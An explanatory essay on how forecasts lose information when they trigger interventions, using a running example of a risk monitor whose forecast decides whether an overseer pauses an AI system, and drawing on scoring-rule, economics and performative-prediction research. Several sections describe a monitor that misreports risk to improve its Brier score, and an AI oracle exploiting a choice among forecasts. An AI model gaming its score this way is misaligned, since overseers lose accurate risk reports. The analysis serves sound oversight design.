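# How forecasts lose their information once they are used to trigger safety interventions

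## Forecasts, scores and thresholds for action

A forecast of harm states how likely something bad is to happen, usually as a probability, and people often use it to decide whether to step in. Some school districts in the United States, for example, predict each pupil's chance of graduating and give extra help to those whose chances look poor. If the help works, those pupils will do better than their forecasts implied. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to illustrate performative prediction, machine-learning researchers' term for a prediction that influences the outcome it predicts.

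*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the worry that forecasts change what they predict to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative, published economic forecast would set off economic activity and so invalidate itself. The problem is especially acute for forecasts that trigger safety measures, because their readers intend to make the predicted harm less likely. Readers may then be unable to tell from the forecast how dangerous a situation is, even when the forecaster knows.

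### A pause at 10%

Suppose a company runs an AI system that might cause serious harm in the coming month. A risk monitor (a person, a market or another AI system that issues forecasts of harm) reports one probability to an overseer, who decides whether to intervene. The overseer follows a trigger, a rule that starts an intervention when the forecast reaches a set threshold. In this example, the overseer pauses the system if the forecast reaches 10%. The system has a 40% chance of causing serious harm if it isn't paused, and a pause removes 95% of that risk.

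The monitor has all of these numbers and tries to report the true probability, but no forecast it announces can be correct. If it announces 40%, the overseer pauses the system and the risk falls to 2%. If it announces 2%, the system keeps running and the risk is 40%. Every other number is wrong too, since any forecast of 10% or more makes the true risk 2% and any lower forecast makes it 40%. This circularity problem arises because the risk depends on the pause, the pause depends on the forecast, and a correct forecast would have to equal the risk.

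*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes an epidemic in which policy makers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 infections exceeds one half. In this stylised case, a wave of infections always occurs without distancing and never occurs with it, so every forecast is wrong.

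A forecast tied to an intervention can lose its information in three ways:

- No correct forecast exists. The monitor above is in this position, and better data would not get it out.
- One forecast fits several states of the world. Suppose that the overseer can also pause systems on other grounds, and that the monitor allows for this. A forecast of 2% then fits a nearly harmless system that will keep running, and it fits equally well a system with a 40% risk that the overseer is about to pause.
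- The forecaster gains by misreporting. Boeken and colleagues imagine a traffic forecaster who falsely predicts a terrible jam on a road where traffic is hard to predict. Drivers move to a road where it is easy to predict, the forecaster scores well there, and nobody ever checks the false claim about the empty road.

### Risk with and without the intervention

Much of the confusion comes from using the word "risk" for two quantities. The untreated risk is the probability of harm if the overseer does not intervene, which is 40% in the example. The treated risk is the probability of harm if the overseer does intervene, which is 2%. An unconditional forecast is a single probability of harm that accounts for whatever the overseer will do. A conditional forecast gives a probability for each action the overseer might take, such as "40% if the system keeps running, 2% if you pause it". Both probabilities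 hold whatever the overseer decides. The climate projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change have this form, since they give future temperatures under several scenarios of air pollution.

*Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions* (Rochberg, 1967), a RAND Corporation paper, discusses the everyday warning "If A isn't done, then B will happen". Rochberg notes that people often use it to mean something much weaker, perhaps that B will become more probable without A, or that B will probably happen even with A. The warning sounds like a statement of the risk if nothing is done, and it leaves out the risk that remains if A is done. An overseer needs both, because a pause that cuts the risk from 40% to 2% is much easier to justify than one that cuts it to 38%.

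Speakers may also have reasons to be vague about whether a forecast assumes that society will respond. The blog post *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* describes climate scientists who fear that a forecast that assumed a response would reduce the worry driving it. The post also attributes part of the wide disagreement over AI risk to unstated assumptions, with some forecasters assuming strict regulation and heavy investment in safety and others assuming neither. That seems plausible, though the post does not measure how much of the disagreement this explains.

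The distinction also determines what a threshold should apply to. In standard decision theory, a threshold comes from comparing payoffs. Wang and Yu (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*, describe a traveller who can ride or walk across a university campus. Riding is worth 4 in any weather, while walking is worth 10 under a clear sky and 2 in snow. If the probability of snow is p, walking is worth 10 − 8p on average, so the traveller should ride when p exceeds three quarters. Under these conditions, Wang and Yu prove that extra information never lowers the decision maker's expected payoff. The example differs from a safety intervention because the traveller's choice does not affect whether it snows, whereas an intervention can change the outcome being forecast.

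Pausing removes 95% of the untreated risk, so it is worthwhile when 0.95 × (untreated risk) × (cost of the harm) exceeds the cost of the pause. A threshold of 10% untreated risk therefore suits an overseer for whom a pause costs 9.5% as much as the harm would. An overseer who compares an unconditional forecast with this threshold is using the wrong quantity, and may decide not to pause because of a low forecast that already assumes a pause is likely.

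### Judging a probability

If a forecaster says 30% and harm follows, the forecast was not necessarily bad. Judging probabilities requires many cases, a payment formula, or both.

The basic test of a forecaster over many cases is calibration, which means that harm follows 30% of the forecasts of 30%, 70% of the forecasts of 70%, and so on. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, calls this essential to a valid probability forecast. Real forecasters can be badly calibrated. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 forecasts of rain and found that it rained after only half of those that gave rain a probability of 80% or more.

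Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated but gives no help in choosing which days to carry an umbrella. Perdomo constructs a case in which forecasts shape the outcomes and match them perfectly, yet explain none of the variation in them.

Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that would reward both honesty and skill. Forecasters at the time could improve their marks by "hedging" or "playing the system", and Brier asked for a scheme that "should influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". For a single event that either happens or does not, the resulting formula is

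loss = (f − y)²

where f is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Brier's own version adds up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2, while the version here runs from 0 to 1.

The Brier score is an example of a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome expects to do best by reporting honestly. It is strictly proper, which means that only honesty does best. The proof takes two lines. If the true probability is p, then

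expected loss = p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²

= (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster controls f and nothing else, so the smallest possible loss comes from setting f equal to p.

The second line splits the loss into two parts. The bias term, (f − p)², measures how far the report lies from the truth. The variance term, p(1 − p), measures how unpredictable the event is. It is zero for a certainty and peaks at 0.25 for an even chance, and an honest forecaster still incurs all of it. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three of ten occasions. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42 on the two-category scale, exactly twice 0.3 × 0.7, so its loss would have come entirely from the variance term. The actual forecasts scored 0.19 because they partly distinguished the wet occasions from the dry ones.

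### When the forecaster can move the outcome

The proof treats p as fixed, an assumption some early writers stated openly. The computer scientist John McCarthy published a paper in 1956 on paying for forecasts. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that its first problem was getting a weatherman to report "his actual subjective probabilities". Boeken and colleagues point out that the 1956 paper listed among its assumptions that neither the forecaster nor the buyer of the forecast "can influence the predicted event". This assumption holds for a forecast of tomorrow's rain, but not for a forecast that triggers an intervention intended to change the event.

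Suppose the overseer in the running example rewards the monitor according to its Brier score, and the monitor optimizes only that score. The forecast changes p, so it changes both terms of the loss.

| Forecast announced | Overseer's action | True risk | Bias term | Variance term | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | No pause | 40% | 0.1444 | 0.2400 | 0.3844 |
| 10% | Pause | 2% | 0.0064 | 0.0196 | 0.0260 |
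| 40% | Pause | 2% | 0.1444 | 0.0196 | 0.1640 |

Forecasts of 2% and 40% miss the true risk by the same distance. Their losses differ only in the variance term, which is small after a pause because harm has become unlikely and therefore easy to predict. A forecast of exactly 10% has the lowest loss, even though it matches neither the untreated nor the treated risk, because it is the closest forecast to the resulting 2% risk that still triggers the pause.

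The overseer in this case at least takes the right action, but that would not be true if the untreated risk were 8%. A correct forecast would then exist, because announcing 8% causes no pause and leaves the risk at 8%. Its expected loss is 0.0736. Announcing 10% causes a needless pause and cuts the risk to 0.4%, yet its expected loss is only 0.0132, so the false alarm scores better than the correct forecast. With these numbers, 10% is the best report for every untreated risk above about 1.1%, so the overseer would see the same figure for a fairly safe system and for one almost certain to do harm.

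Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways a forecaster can do well, by learning how the world is or by steering it towards a state that is easier to forecast. A score calculated only from forecasts and outcomes rewards both.

### Goodhart's law, the Lucas critique and ordinary error

These failures are related to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a family that buys books after learning that the number of books at home predicts a student's success. They explain that performative prediction is broader because it can occur without anyone trying to manipulate anything. For example, a navigation app that recommends the fastest route can send enough drivers there to clog it. The circularity at 10% doesn't require manipulation either, since it arises with an honest monitor and a pause that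 works as planned. A monitor that shades its reports to improve its Brier score is much closer to Goodhart's law, because the score has become its target.

The Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas set out in 1976, is that a statistical relationship observed under one policy may break down under another because people adjust their behaviour. The usual example is a central bank that tries to exploit a historical link between high inflation and low unemployment. Firms and households come to expect the inflation, and the link disappears. Perdomo considers the problem of self-affecting forecasts central to this critique, and the two are related, since a 40% risk estimated before the company had any trigger no longer describes the system once the trigger is in force. But Lucas was writing about changes of policy, where a forecaster can in principle solve the problem by modelling how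 people will respond to the new policy. In the running example, the policy stays the same and the monitor already has exact information about how the overseer will respond.

Ordinary forecasting error comes from too little data, a poor model or bad luck, and more evidence usually reduces it. The monitor in the example has no such error, because the untreated risk, the treated risk and the trigger are all known. Even so, any single number it announced would be wrong.

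## When a forecast can still be right after it is acted on

Many public forecasts of human affairs can still be correct after people respond to them, unlike the monitor's, for which no announced number can be correct. Whether a forecast has this problem depends a good deal on whether people respond gradually or all at once. Economists and sociologists argued for much of the twentieth century over whether every such forecast has it.

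Write R(f) for the probability of harm that follows when the monitor announces f. A self-consistent forecast is one that is still correct after the monitor has announced it and the overseer has acted on it, so it satisfies

f = R(f)

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point of R. When the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, as with tomorrow's rain, R takes the same value for every f, and that value is the only fixed point.

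### The dispute over public prediction

Morgenstern's 1928 argument contrasted nature with society. Predicting a recession may change whether or when it happens, whereas predicting an eclipse has no effect on it. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Morgenstern concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could not produce valid economic forecasts, and he thought the same difficulty applied to predictions about the social world in general.

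The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in a handbook of sociology, notes that the main application was to racial discrimination, but that Merton illustrated the idea with an invented bank run, in which depositors wrongly believe that a sound bank is failing and make it fail by withdrawing their money. Merton also described the opposite, the "suicidal prophecy", in which people's response to a belief makes it false. Forecasts that trigger safety measures are usually of this second kind.

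Two papers published in 1954 argued that a correct public forecast usually exists, even when people react to it. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished private predictions, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which can, and asked when a public prediction of prices would still come true. Herbert Simon studied the same problem for election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (an underdog effect).

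Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if the published forecast showed an even race, but each point of forecast support above 50% lowers the candidate's result by half a point because some supporters stay at home. If a pollster publishes 60%, the candidate will win 55%. If the pollster publishes 55%, the candidate will win 57.5%. A pollster who understands the effect can publish 56.7%, which will match the result.

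Simon's general argument can be drawn in a square, with the possible forecasts along the bottom, the possible outcomes up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. The curve R runs from the left edge to the right edge. If it stays inside the square and has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at any such point is self-consistent. In symbols, R(f) − f is at least zero at f = 0 and at most zero at f = 1, so if it changes continuously it must equal zero somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to forecasts of many quantities at once.

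The proof shows that a correct forecast exists but gives no practical way to find one, a gap that Perdomo set out to fill seventy years later. Critics also objected to Simon's use of continuous variables, since votes come in whole numbers. This seems a minor problem in a large electorate, where rounding barely changes the result, and it is even less of one for a probability, which can take any value between 0 and 1.

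Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, later extended the question to a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct version.

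### Why a hard threshold breaks the argument

The 1954 argument requires R(f) to be continuous, but a trigger makes it jump. In the running example, the overseer pauses at any forecast of 10% or more, and a pause removes 95% of the untreated risk r. So R(f) equals r for forecasts below 10% and 0.05r for all others.

Now suppose that the untreated risk r is 10% or more. A correct forecast below 10% would have to equal r, which is too large. A correct forecast of 10% or more would have to equal 0.05r, which is at most 5%. So no correct unconditional forecast exists for these systems, which are exactly the ones the overseer set up the trigger to catch. If r is below 10%, the monitor can announce r and be correct.

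How often this happens in practice is debatable. A reader's comment under *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* answers the post with the 1954 argument, but adds that the argument fails when the response is discontinuous, as when a friend deliberately sets out to thwart your prediction of their half-marathon time. The commenter considers such cases pathological and unlike forecasts of things such as global warming. That may be fair for warming, where thousands of people and governments respond by different amounts at different times. It is much less convincing for a safety rule with a published cut-off, because such a rule makes the response discontinuous on purpose.

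Cut-offs are not unusual. Schools that give extra help to pupils with poor predicted chances of graduating often use one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites earlier research which found that, in Wisconsin, the actual graduation rate jumps at the cut-off.

### Smoothing the trigger

One obvious repair is to make the response gradual. Suppose the overseer pauses with probability f/0.2 for forecasts up to 20%, and always pauses above that. A forecast of 5% then leads to a pause one time in four, and a forecast of 10% leads to one half the time. The same arithmetic applies to an overseer who restricts the system by degrees, as long as each degree of restriction removes a proportionate share of the risk. For forecasts up to 20%,

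R(f) = r × (1 − 0.95 × f/0.2) = r(1 − 4.75f)

Setting this equal to f and solving gives the self-consistent forecast:

f = r/(1 + 4.75r)

There is only one, because R never rises as f increases and so cannot meet the diagonal twice.

| Untreated risk | Self-consistent forecast | Chance of a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.8% | 34% |
| 40% | 13.8% | 69% |
| 80% | 16.7% | 83% |

The monitor's forecasts can now be accurate, and they still rank systems from safest to most dangerous, but they differ much less than the untreated risks do. When the untreated risk doubles from 40% to 80%, the forecast rises by less than three percentage points. Even a system that was certain to cause harm without a pause would get a forecast of only 17.4%.

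An overseer who knows the formula can work backwards from the forecast to the untreated risk, but small errors in the forecast become larger errors in the inferred risk. Suppose the monitor's forecast is off by one percentage point in either direction. If the untreated risk is 10%, the overseer will infer something between 8% and 12%, which is probably good enough. At 40%, the inferred range is 33% to 50%. At 80%, a forecast one point too low implies an untreated risk of 61%, and a forecast one point too high implies a risk of more than 100%. It is hard to forecast a rare kind of harm to within one point, so the overseer can't reliably infer the untreated risk when it is high.

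A steeper ramp squeezes the forecasts into a narrower range. If the overseer never pauses below 9%, always pauses above 11%, and raises the probability of pausing evenly in between, the self-consistent forecasts for untreated risks of 10%, 40% and 80% are 9.2%, 10.6% and 10.8%. All three fall on the ramp because the overseer never pauses on a forecast below 9%, which leaves the risk higher than forecast, and always pauses on one above 11%, which makes the risk lower than forecast.

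The gradual trigger also reduces safety. With the ramp that ends at 20%, the overseer leaves a system with a 40% untreated risk running 31% of the time. The overall risk is then 13.8%, compared with 2% if the overseer always paused the system. The forecast becomes correct partly because the overseer prevents the harm less reliably.

### A better score for a wrong forecast

So far we have assumed that the monitor is designed to report the true risk. Suppose instead that it is designed only to minimize expected Brier loss, and that the untreated risk is 40% under the gradual trigger. The self-consistent forecast of 13.8% has an expected loss of 0.119, all from the variance term. If the monitor announces 20%, the overseer is certain to pause and the true risk falls to 2%. The expected loss is then 0.052 (0.0324 from bias and 0.0196 from variance), less than half that of the self-consistent forecast,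 even though the announced risk is 18 percentage points too high.

A forecast of 20% is the best one available to the monitor for every system with an untreated risk above about 13.6%. A monitor that optimizes its Brier score will therefore announce 20% for all of these systems, and the ranking by risk that the gradual trigger had made possible is lost again.

Suppose the monitor starts at the self-consistent forecast of 13.8% and raises its report by one point. The overseer pauses slightly more often, the true risk falls to 11.9%, and the report is now 2.9 points too high. Because the Brier score squares errors, this adds only 0.0008 to the expected loss. The variance term in that loss drops by 0.0141, since harm has become rarer and easier to predict. For a small misreport, the penalty for inaccuracy grows with the square of its size, while the gain in predictability grows in proportion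 to its size. The monitor therefore gains by moving its report a little in one direction or the other, unless the forecast has no influence at that point or the event has a probability of exactly 50%.

In this case the false report at least prevents harm. That is luck, because the Brier score favours predictable outcomes whether they are good or bad. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI system forecasts a run on a bank, with readers who consult the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. The formula they choose for the readers' response makes forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all self-consistent. The forecast with the lowest Brier loss is none of these. It is 100%, which raises the true probability of a run to 94.6% and has an expected loss of 0.054,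 compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 10%. (Several self-consistent forecasts can exist here because alarm feeds on itself. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, worries that an AI oracle could exploit the choice among them.)

Oesterheld and colleagues treat a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is out, which makes honesty the same thing as self-consistency. They then ask how far proper scoring rules encourage it. Their answers are mostly negative:

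- No strictly proper scoring rule is safe in general. For any such rule, they construct a situation with exactly one self-consistent forecast, and with people who respond only mildly, in which some other forecast still earns a better expected score.
- Such situations are the norm. If nature draws the response at random from a broad family of smooth functions, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is also self-consistent is zero, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.
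- The size of the error depends on the steepness of the response, meaning the number of points by which the true probability moves when the forecast moves by one. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast can miss the resulting probability by at most half the steepness. A steepness of 0.2 thus allows an error of up to 10 percentage points.

For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the overseer knows a limit on how steeply the response can change with the forecast, some proper scoring rule will keep the forecast's error as small as the overseer likes. Payments under their rule grow exponentially with the forecast probability, and they prove that any rule with the same guarantee must reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. They point out that nobody would realistically pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy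 near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. An AI system trained with such a rule might learn to forecast badly where accuracy earned little. With three or more possible outcomes, every proper scoring rule leaves some error at least roughly proportional to the forecaster's influence. The guarantee also doesn't cover a hard trigger, because the response at the threshold is infinitely steep.

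They also estimated the size of the errors by simulating 1,000 random linear responses over five possible outcomes. For the 948 whose computations finished in time, they found the forecast with the best Brier score. On average, these forecasts were 0.10 away from the resulting probabilities and 0.15 away from the self-consistent forecast. These are straight-line distances between lists of five probabilities, so they are not quite percentage points. The simulations are a rough guide at best for safety triggers. The yes-or-no version covered only responses in which a higher forecast makes the event more likely, whereas a safety trigger is supposed to make it less likely, often with a much steeper response.

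Other changes to the scoring may help. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that strictly proper rules fail to deter experts from manipulating a yes-or-no event. In Chan's model, which allows for audits as well as influential forecasts, a simple class of scoring rules removes the incentive to manipulate.

### Stable models and optimal models

Machine-learning researchers met the same problem in a different form. They usually train a model on past data, deploy it, notice that it has become less accurate because people have responded to it, and retrain it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the framework, defined two possible goals for this process.

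A model is performatively stable if, on the data that arise when people use it, no other model would do better. Retraining it on those data would give back the same model, so its owner has no reason to retrain it. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is judged on the data that its own use would produce. Unlike stability, optimality takes into account how switching models would change the data.

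Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues use a biased coin to show that a stable forecast can differ from an optimal one. A feature, x, equals either 1 or −1. The coin lands heads with probability 0.5 + μx + εθx, where μ is the true effect of the feature, θ is the effect the model assumes and ε is the strength of the model's influence. The model forecasts 0.5 + θx. The stable choice, θ = μ/(1 − ε), makes the forecast equal the probability that results from it. The optimal choice, θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), minimizes the expected squared error after accounting for the model's influence on the coin.

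If μ and ε are both 0.2 and x is 1, the stable model forecasts heads with probability 75%, and the true probability is also 75%. The optimal model forecasts 83.3%, but this raises the true probability only to 76.7%. Its expected loss is still slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable.

For a single probability and a strictly proper score, a stable forecast is the same as a self-consistent one. Under the gradual trigger with an untreated risk of 40%, the stable forecast is 13.8% and the optimal forecast is 20%, which is false. An overseer who wants to know the risk should therefore want a stable monitor. But the data that a stable model brings about never contradict it, even if a different model would have led to a much better result. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this weakness to an echo chamber. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*,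 Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress that stable models can be far from optimal, and they develop methods for finding optimal ones directly. The optimal model is preferable if the loss measures the harm that people suffer, but if the loss measures only forecasting error, optimizing it encourages the manipulation that Oesterheld and colleagues describe.

### Finding a stable forecast

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the loss function is suitably curved and people respond mildly enough. Precisely, the sensitivity of the data to the model and the shape of the loss combine into a quantity, now written ρ, that must be below 1. Each round of retraining then reduces the distance to the stable model to at most ρ times its previous value.

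For a single forecast with a Brier score, ρ is the steepness of the response. Under the gradual trigger, the steepness is 4.75r, where r is the untreated risk, so retraining works when r is below about 21%. When r is 40%, the steepness is 1.9 and each correction overshoots. If a monitor always forecasts the latest observed risk, its forecasts will swing further and further from 13.8% until they alternate between 2% and 36.2%.

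For complicated models, no method cleverer than simple retraining seems able to avoid overshooting. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that once ρ rises even slightly above 1, finding a stable model is as hard in general as finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary game, a problem that computer scientists doubt can be solved efficiently. This holds even for a squared loss and a linear response. But the difficulty comes from models with many parameters, so a monitor that announces one probability and knows the overseer's response can still find the self-consistent forecast by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

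None of these methods helps with a hard trigger, for which no stable forecast exists. Retraining on the latest data would make the monitor in the original example alternate between 40% and 2% forever. Farina and Perdomo instead let the forecaster choose at random among several models. They call a mixture of models stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on all the data the mixture produced. They prove that a stable mixture can always be found, however abruptly people respond. To find one, the forecaster runs any standard learning algorithm whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, then picks at random among the models it produced. For squared loss, the remaining gap between the mixture's average loss and that of the best single model is roughly inversely proportional to the number of rounds.

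Perdomo had already proved a similar result, that a forecaster who may randomise can always make calibrated forecasts of a yes-or-no event, even if the forecasts influence the event, as long as they don't influence the information they are based on. Finding such forecasts takes about as much data and computing as ordinary learning. The result holds even when a forecast triggers action by crossing a threshold, so in that sense Morgenstern was wrong.

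The result is less useful to an overseer than it sounds. Suppose the monitor in the original example announces the average rate of harm over all past months. While the average is below 10%, the overseer lets the system run, so harm becomes common and the average rises. Once it reaches 10%, the overseer pauses the system and the average drifts down again. The forecasts settle around 10%. With an untreated risk of 40%, the overseer pauses the system in about 79% of months, and harm follows in about 10% of all months, as forecast. With an untreated risk of 80%, the overseer pauses it in about 92% of months, and the forecasts still settle around 10%.

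Even the calibration holds only when forecasts just below the threshold are grouped with those at or just above it. In the 40% case, harm follows 40% of the forecasts just below the threshold and only 2% of the others. Perdomo's guarantee applies only to tests that change continuously with the forecast, and such tests cannot separate 9.99% from 10%. The overseer can easily separate them by checking whether the system was running. From the forecast alone, the overseer can tell only that the untreated risk is about 10% or higher.

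## Reading danger from a forecast that already expects a response

So far the overseer has followed a rule without asking what the forecast meant. Central bankers, bank regulators and company boards usually have more freedom. They look at a forecast or a market price, work out how bad things are, and decide what to do. Forecasters know this and allow for the likely response. A moderate forecast may then mean either that there is little danger, or that there is great danger and forecasters expect the overseer to deal with it.

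### Central banks that watch inflation forecasts

In the 1990s several economists suggested that central banks could use private forecasts of inflation to set policy. If forecasters expected inflation above the target, the bank would tighten policy until they no longer did. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, found that strict targeting of this kind typically has no rational expectations equilibrium, that is, no combination of forecasts and policies in which people make the best use of what they know and nobody is systematically wrong.

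A much simpler model than theirs shows why. Suppose the target is 2%, and forecasters know that inflation will reach s% if the bank does nothing. Each unit of tightening lowers inflation by one point, and the bank tightens by λ units for every point by which the forecast, f, exceeds the target. A correct forecast then satisfies

f = s − λ(f − 2)

which gives

f − 2 = (s − 2)/(1 + λ)

If inflation is heading for 7% and λ is 9, the correct forecast is 2.5%. If λ is 99, it is 2.05%. The more strongly the bank responds to the forecast, the less the forecast moves, and the more a small forecasting error matters. With λ at 99, an error of a tenth of a point changes policy by 9.9 units. Strict targeting is the limiting case, in which the forecast is always 2%. The bank would see the same forecast whether inflation was heading for 7%, which requires five units of tightening, or for 3%, which requires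 one.

Looser rules have a different weakness. In their abstract, Bernanke and Woodford describe economies with more general forecast-based rules as particularly prone to indeterminacy, meaning that many equilibria are possible. Firms and workers base prices and wages partly on the inflation they expect, so several paths for inflation may each be self-fulfilling, and the rule does not determine which one people will expect.

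Bernanke and Woodford concluded that private forecasts may contain useful information, but that a central bank must ultimately rely on an explicit structural model, a set of equations describing how the economy works. Woolsey (2011), in *Bernanke and Woodford on Targeting the Forecast*, points to a passage in which they allow the bank to feed private estimates of economic shocks into its own model. Those estimates describe the shocks themselves, so they need not shrink when the bank responds well. An overseer could similarly use a monitor's list of faults found in a system and then estimate the risk independently.

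Woolsey objects that the argument assumes a single true model that all the forecasters know. If they all knew it, the bank could hire one of them. In practice nobody has the true model and forecasters disagree, so Woolsey would have the bank adjust its own forecast somewhat in light of theirs. This is a fair criticism of relying on the bank's model alone, but the adjustment doesn't restore the information that strict targeting removes.

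### Asking for the policy setting

The economist Scott Sumner has long argued that central banks should ask traders a different question. In *A Market-Driven Nominal GDP Targeting Regime* (2013), he supposes the Federal Reserve wants nominal GDP, the economy's total output in current dollars, to grow by 3.65% over the next year. The Fed offers to buy or sell contracts at $1.0365 each. A contract pays $1.05 if nominal GDP grows by 5%, $1.02 if it grows by 2%, and so on.

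The Fed holds a separate auction for each interest rate it might set. At 2%, most traders expect growth above the 3.65% target and want to buy contracts, while at 2.5% most expect growth below it and want to sell. If purchases and sales roughly balance at 2.25%, the Fed sets that rate, honours the contracts from that auction and cancels the rest. Expected growth is then 3.65% whatever the state of the economy, but the auctions reveal which interest rate is needed to achieve it.

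In an exchange in Cato Unbound (2009), Sumner conceded that one of his earlier proposals, which used the price of nominal GDP futures to guide policy, was open to the circularity objection. He also reported that Bernanke and Woodford themselves recommended having the market predict the best policy setting.

The auctions require the bank to choose its policy instrument in advance, and in a deep slump there may be no interest rate above zero at which they balance. Sumner therefore prefers a design in which trading moves the money supply directly. Each dollar bet on excessive growth might cause the Fed to sell $1,000 of securities, which would reduce the money supply. Critics pointed out that traders would then wait until the last minute, when they would know most about the economy and policy. Sumner accepts that this is a problem for the direct design, though not for the auctions.

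The same approach could work for an overseer who can restrict an AI system by degrees. Suppose the overseer wants to bring the risk of harm down to 4% and asks how strong a restriction this would take. A system with an untreated risk of 40% needs a restriction that removes 90% of the risk, while a system with an untreated risk of 8% needs one that removes half. The risk ends up at 4% in both cases, but the overseer can work out the untreated risk from the strength of the restriction needed. If the only choice is whether to pause, the answer is yes or no. The overseer can act on that answer but can't use it to tell a risk of 15% from one of 80%.

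Most markets that overseers watch were not designed to answer such questions. In a 2018 Econlib post, Sumner imagines a leader who is tempted by reckless trade policies but treats the stock market as a gauge of success. When the policies become more likely, share prices fall only a little, because investors expect the leader to see the fall and back down. The leader can't easily tell this small drop from the market's ordinary movements. Sumner still thinks watching the market is probably better than ignoring it.

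### A model of rescue

Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, worked out when an overseer can see through such a price. Their overseer might be a regulator deciding whether to step in at a bank, or a board deciding whether to replace a chief executive. Events happen in this order:

1. Chance determines the firm's fundamental, θ, which is the cash flow to expect if nobody intervenes. A low fundamental means that the firm is in trouble. Traders know θ, but the overseer does not.
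2. Traders set the price of one of the firm's securities, such as its shares.
3. The overseer sees the price and also receives a private signal of θ. The signal can be wrong by up to κ in either direction, and every error within that range is equally likely.
4. The overseer decides whether to intervene. Intervention raises the expected cash flow by T, the corrective gain, but it has a cost for the overseer, who therefore wants to intervene only if θ is below some cut-off.

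An equilibrium has to meet two conditions. The price must be right given what the overseer will do:

price = value without intervention + (probability of intervention × gain in value from intervention)

The overseer must use the price and the signal together to estimate the benefit of intervening, then intervene if the expected benefit exceeds the cost and hold back if it is less than the cost.

When intervention lowers the value of the security, firms in worse condition always have lower prices, and Bond and colleagues prove that the overseer can then read the fundamental from the price without any other signal. For example, a regulator might force a bank to sell its assets cheaply to repay depositors, which leaves less for shareholders. Prices are harder to interpret when interventions help, as safety measures are meant to.

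Suppose the cut-off is 50, T is always 20, and the security is worth exactly the expected cash flow. If the overseer intervenes in the right cases and traders expect this, prices are as follows.

| Fundamental | Overseer's action | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Rescue | 40 |
| 40 | Rescue | 60 |
| 60 | None | 60 |
| 80 | None | 80 |

A price of 60 could belong to a troubled firm that traders expect the overseer to rescue or to a healthy firm that they expect the overseer to leave alone. The same is true of every price between 50 and 70.

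The overseer can use its own signal to work out which fundamental produced the price, if the signal is accurate enough. Suppose κ is 8, the price is 60 and the signal is 45. Judging by the signal alone, the fundamental could be anywhere from 37 to 53, on either side of the cut-off. Judging by the price alone, it could be 40 or 60. Only 40 fits both, so the overseer should intervene. But if κ is 15, a signal of 50 is possible at both 40 and 60, and the overseer can't tell which it is. The two ranges of possible signals don't overlap only if κ is below 10, half of T.

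In the running example, suppose the monitor correctly expects the overseer to pause every system with an untreated risk of 10% or more, and no others. Systems that need no pause then have forecasts equal to their untreated risks, from 0% to just under 10%. Systems that need a pause have forecasts of a twentieth of their untreated risks, from 0.5% to 5%. The highest forecasts, those above 5%, therefore all come from systems that need no pause. A forecast between 0.5% and 5% could come from either group, and the overseer needs a private estimate of the untreated risk to tell which. The two possible risks are closest at a forecast of 0.5%, where the untreated risk is either 0.5% or 10%, so the estimate's error must always be less than half that gap, or 4.75 percentage points.

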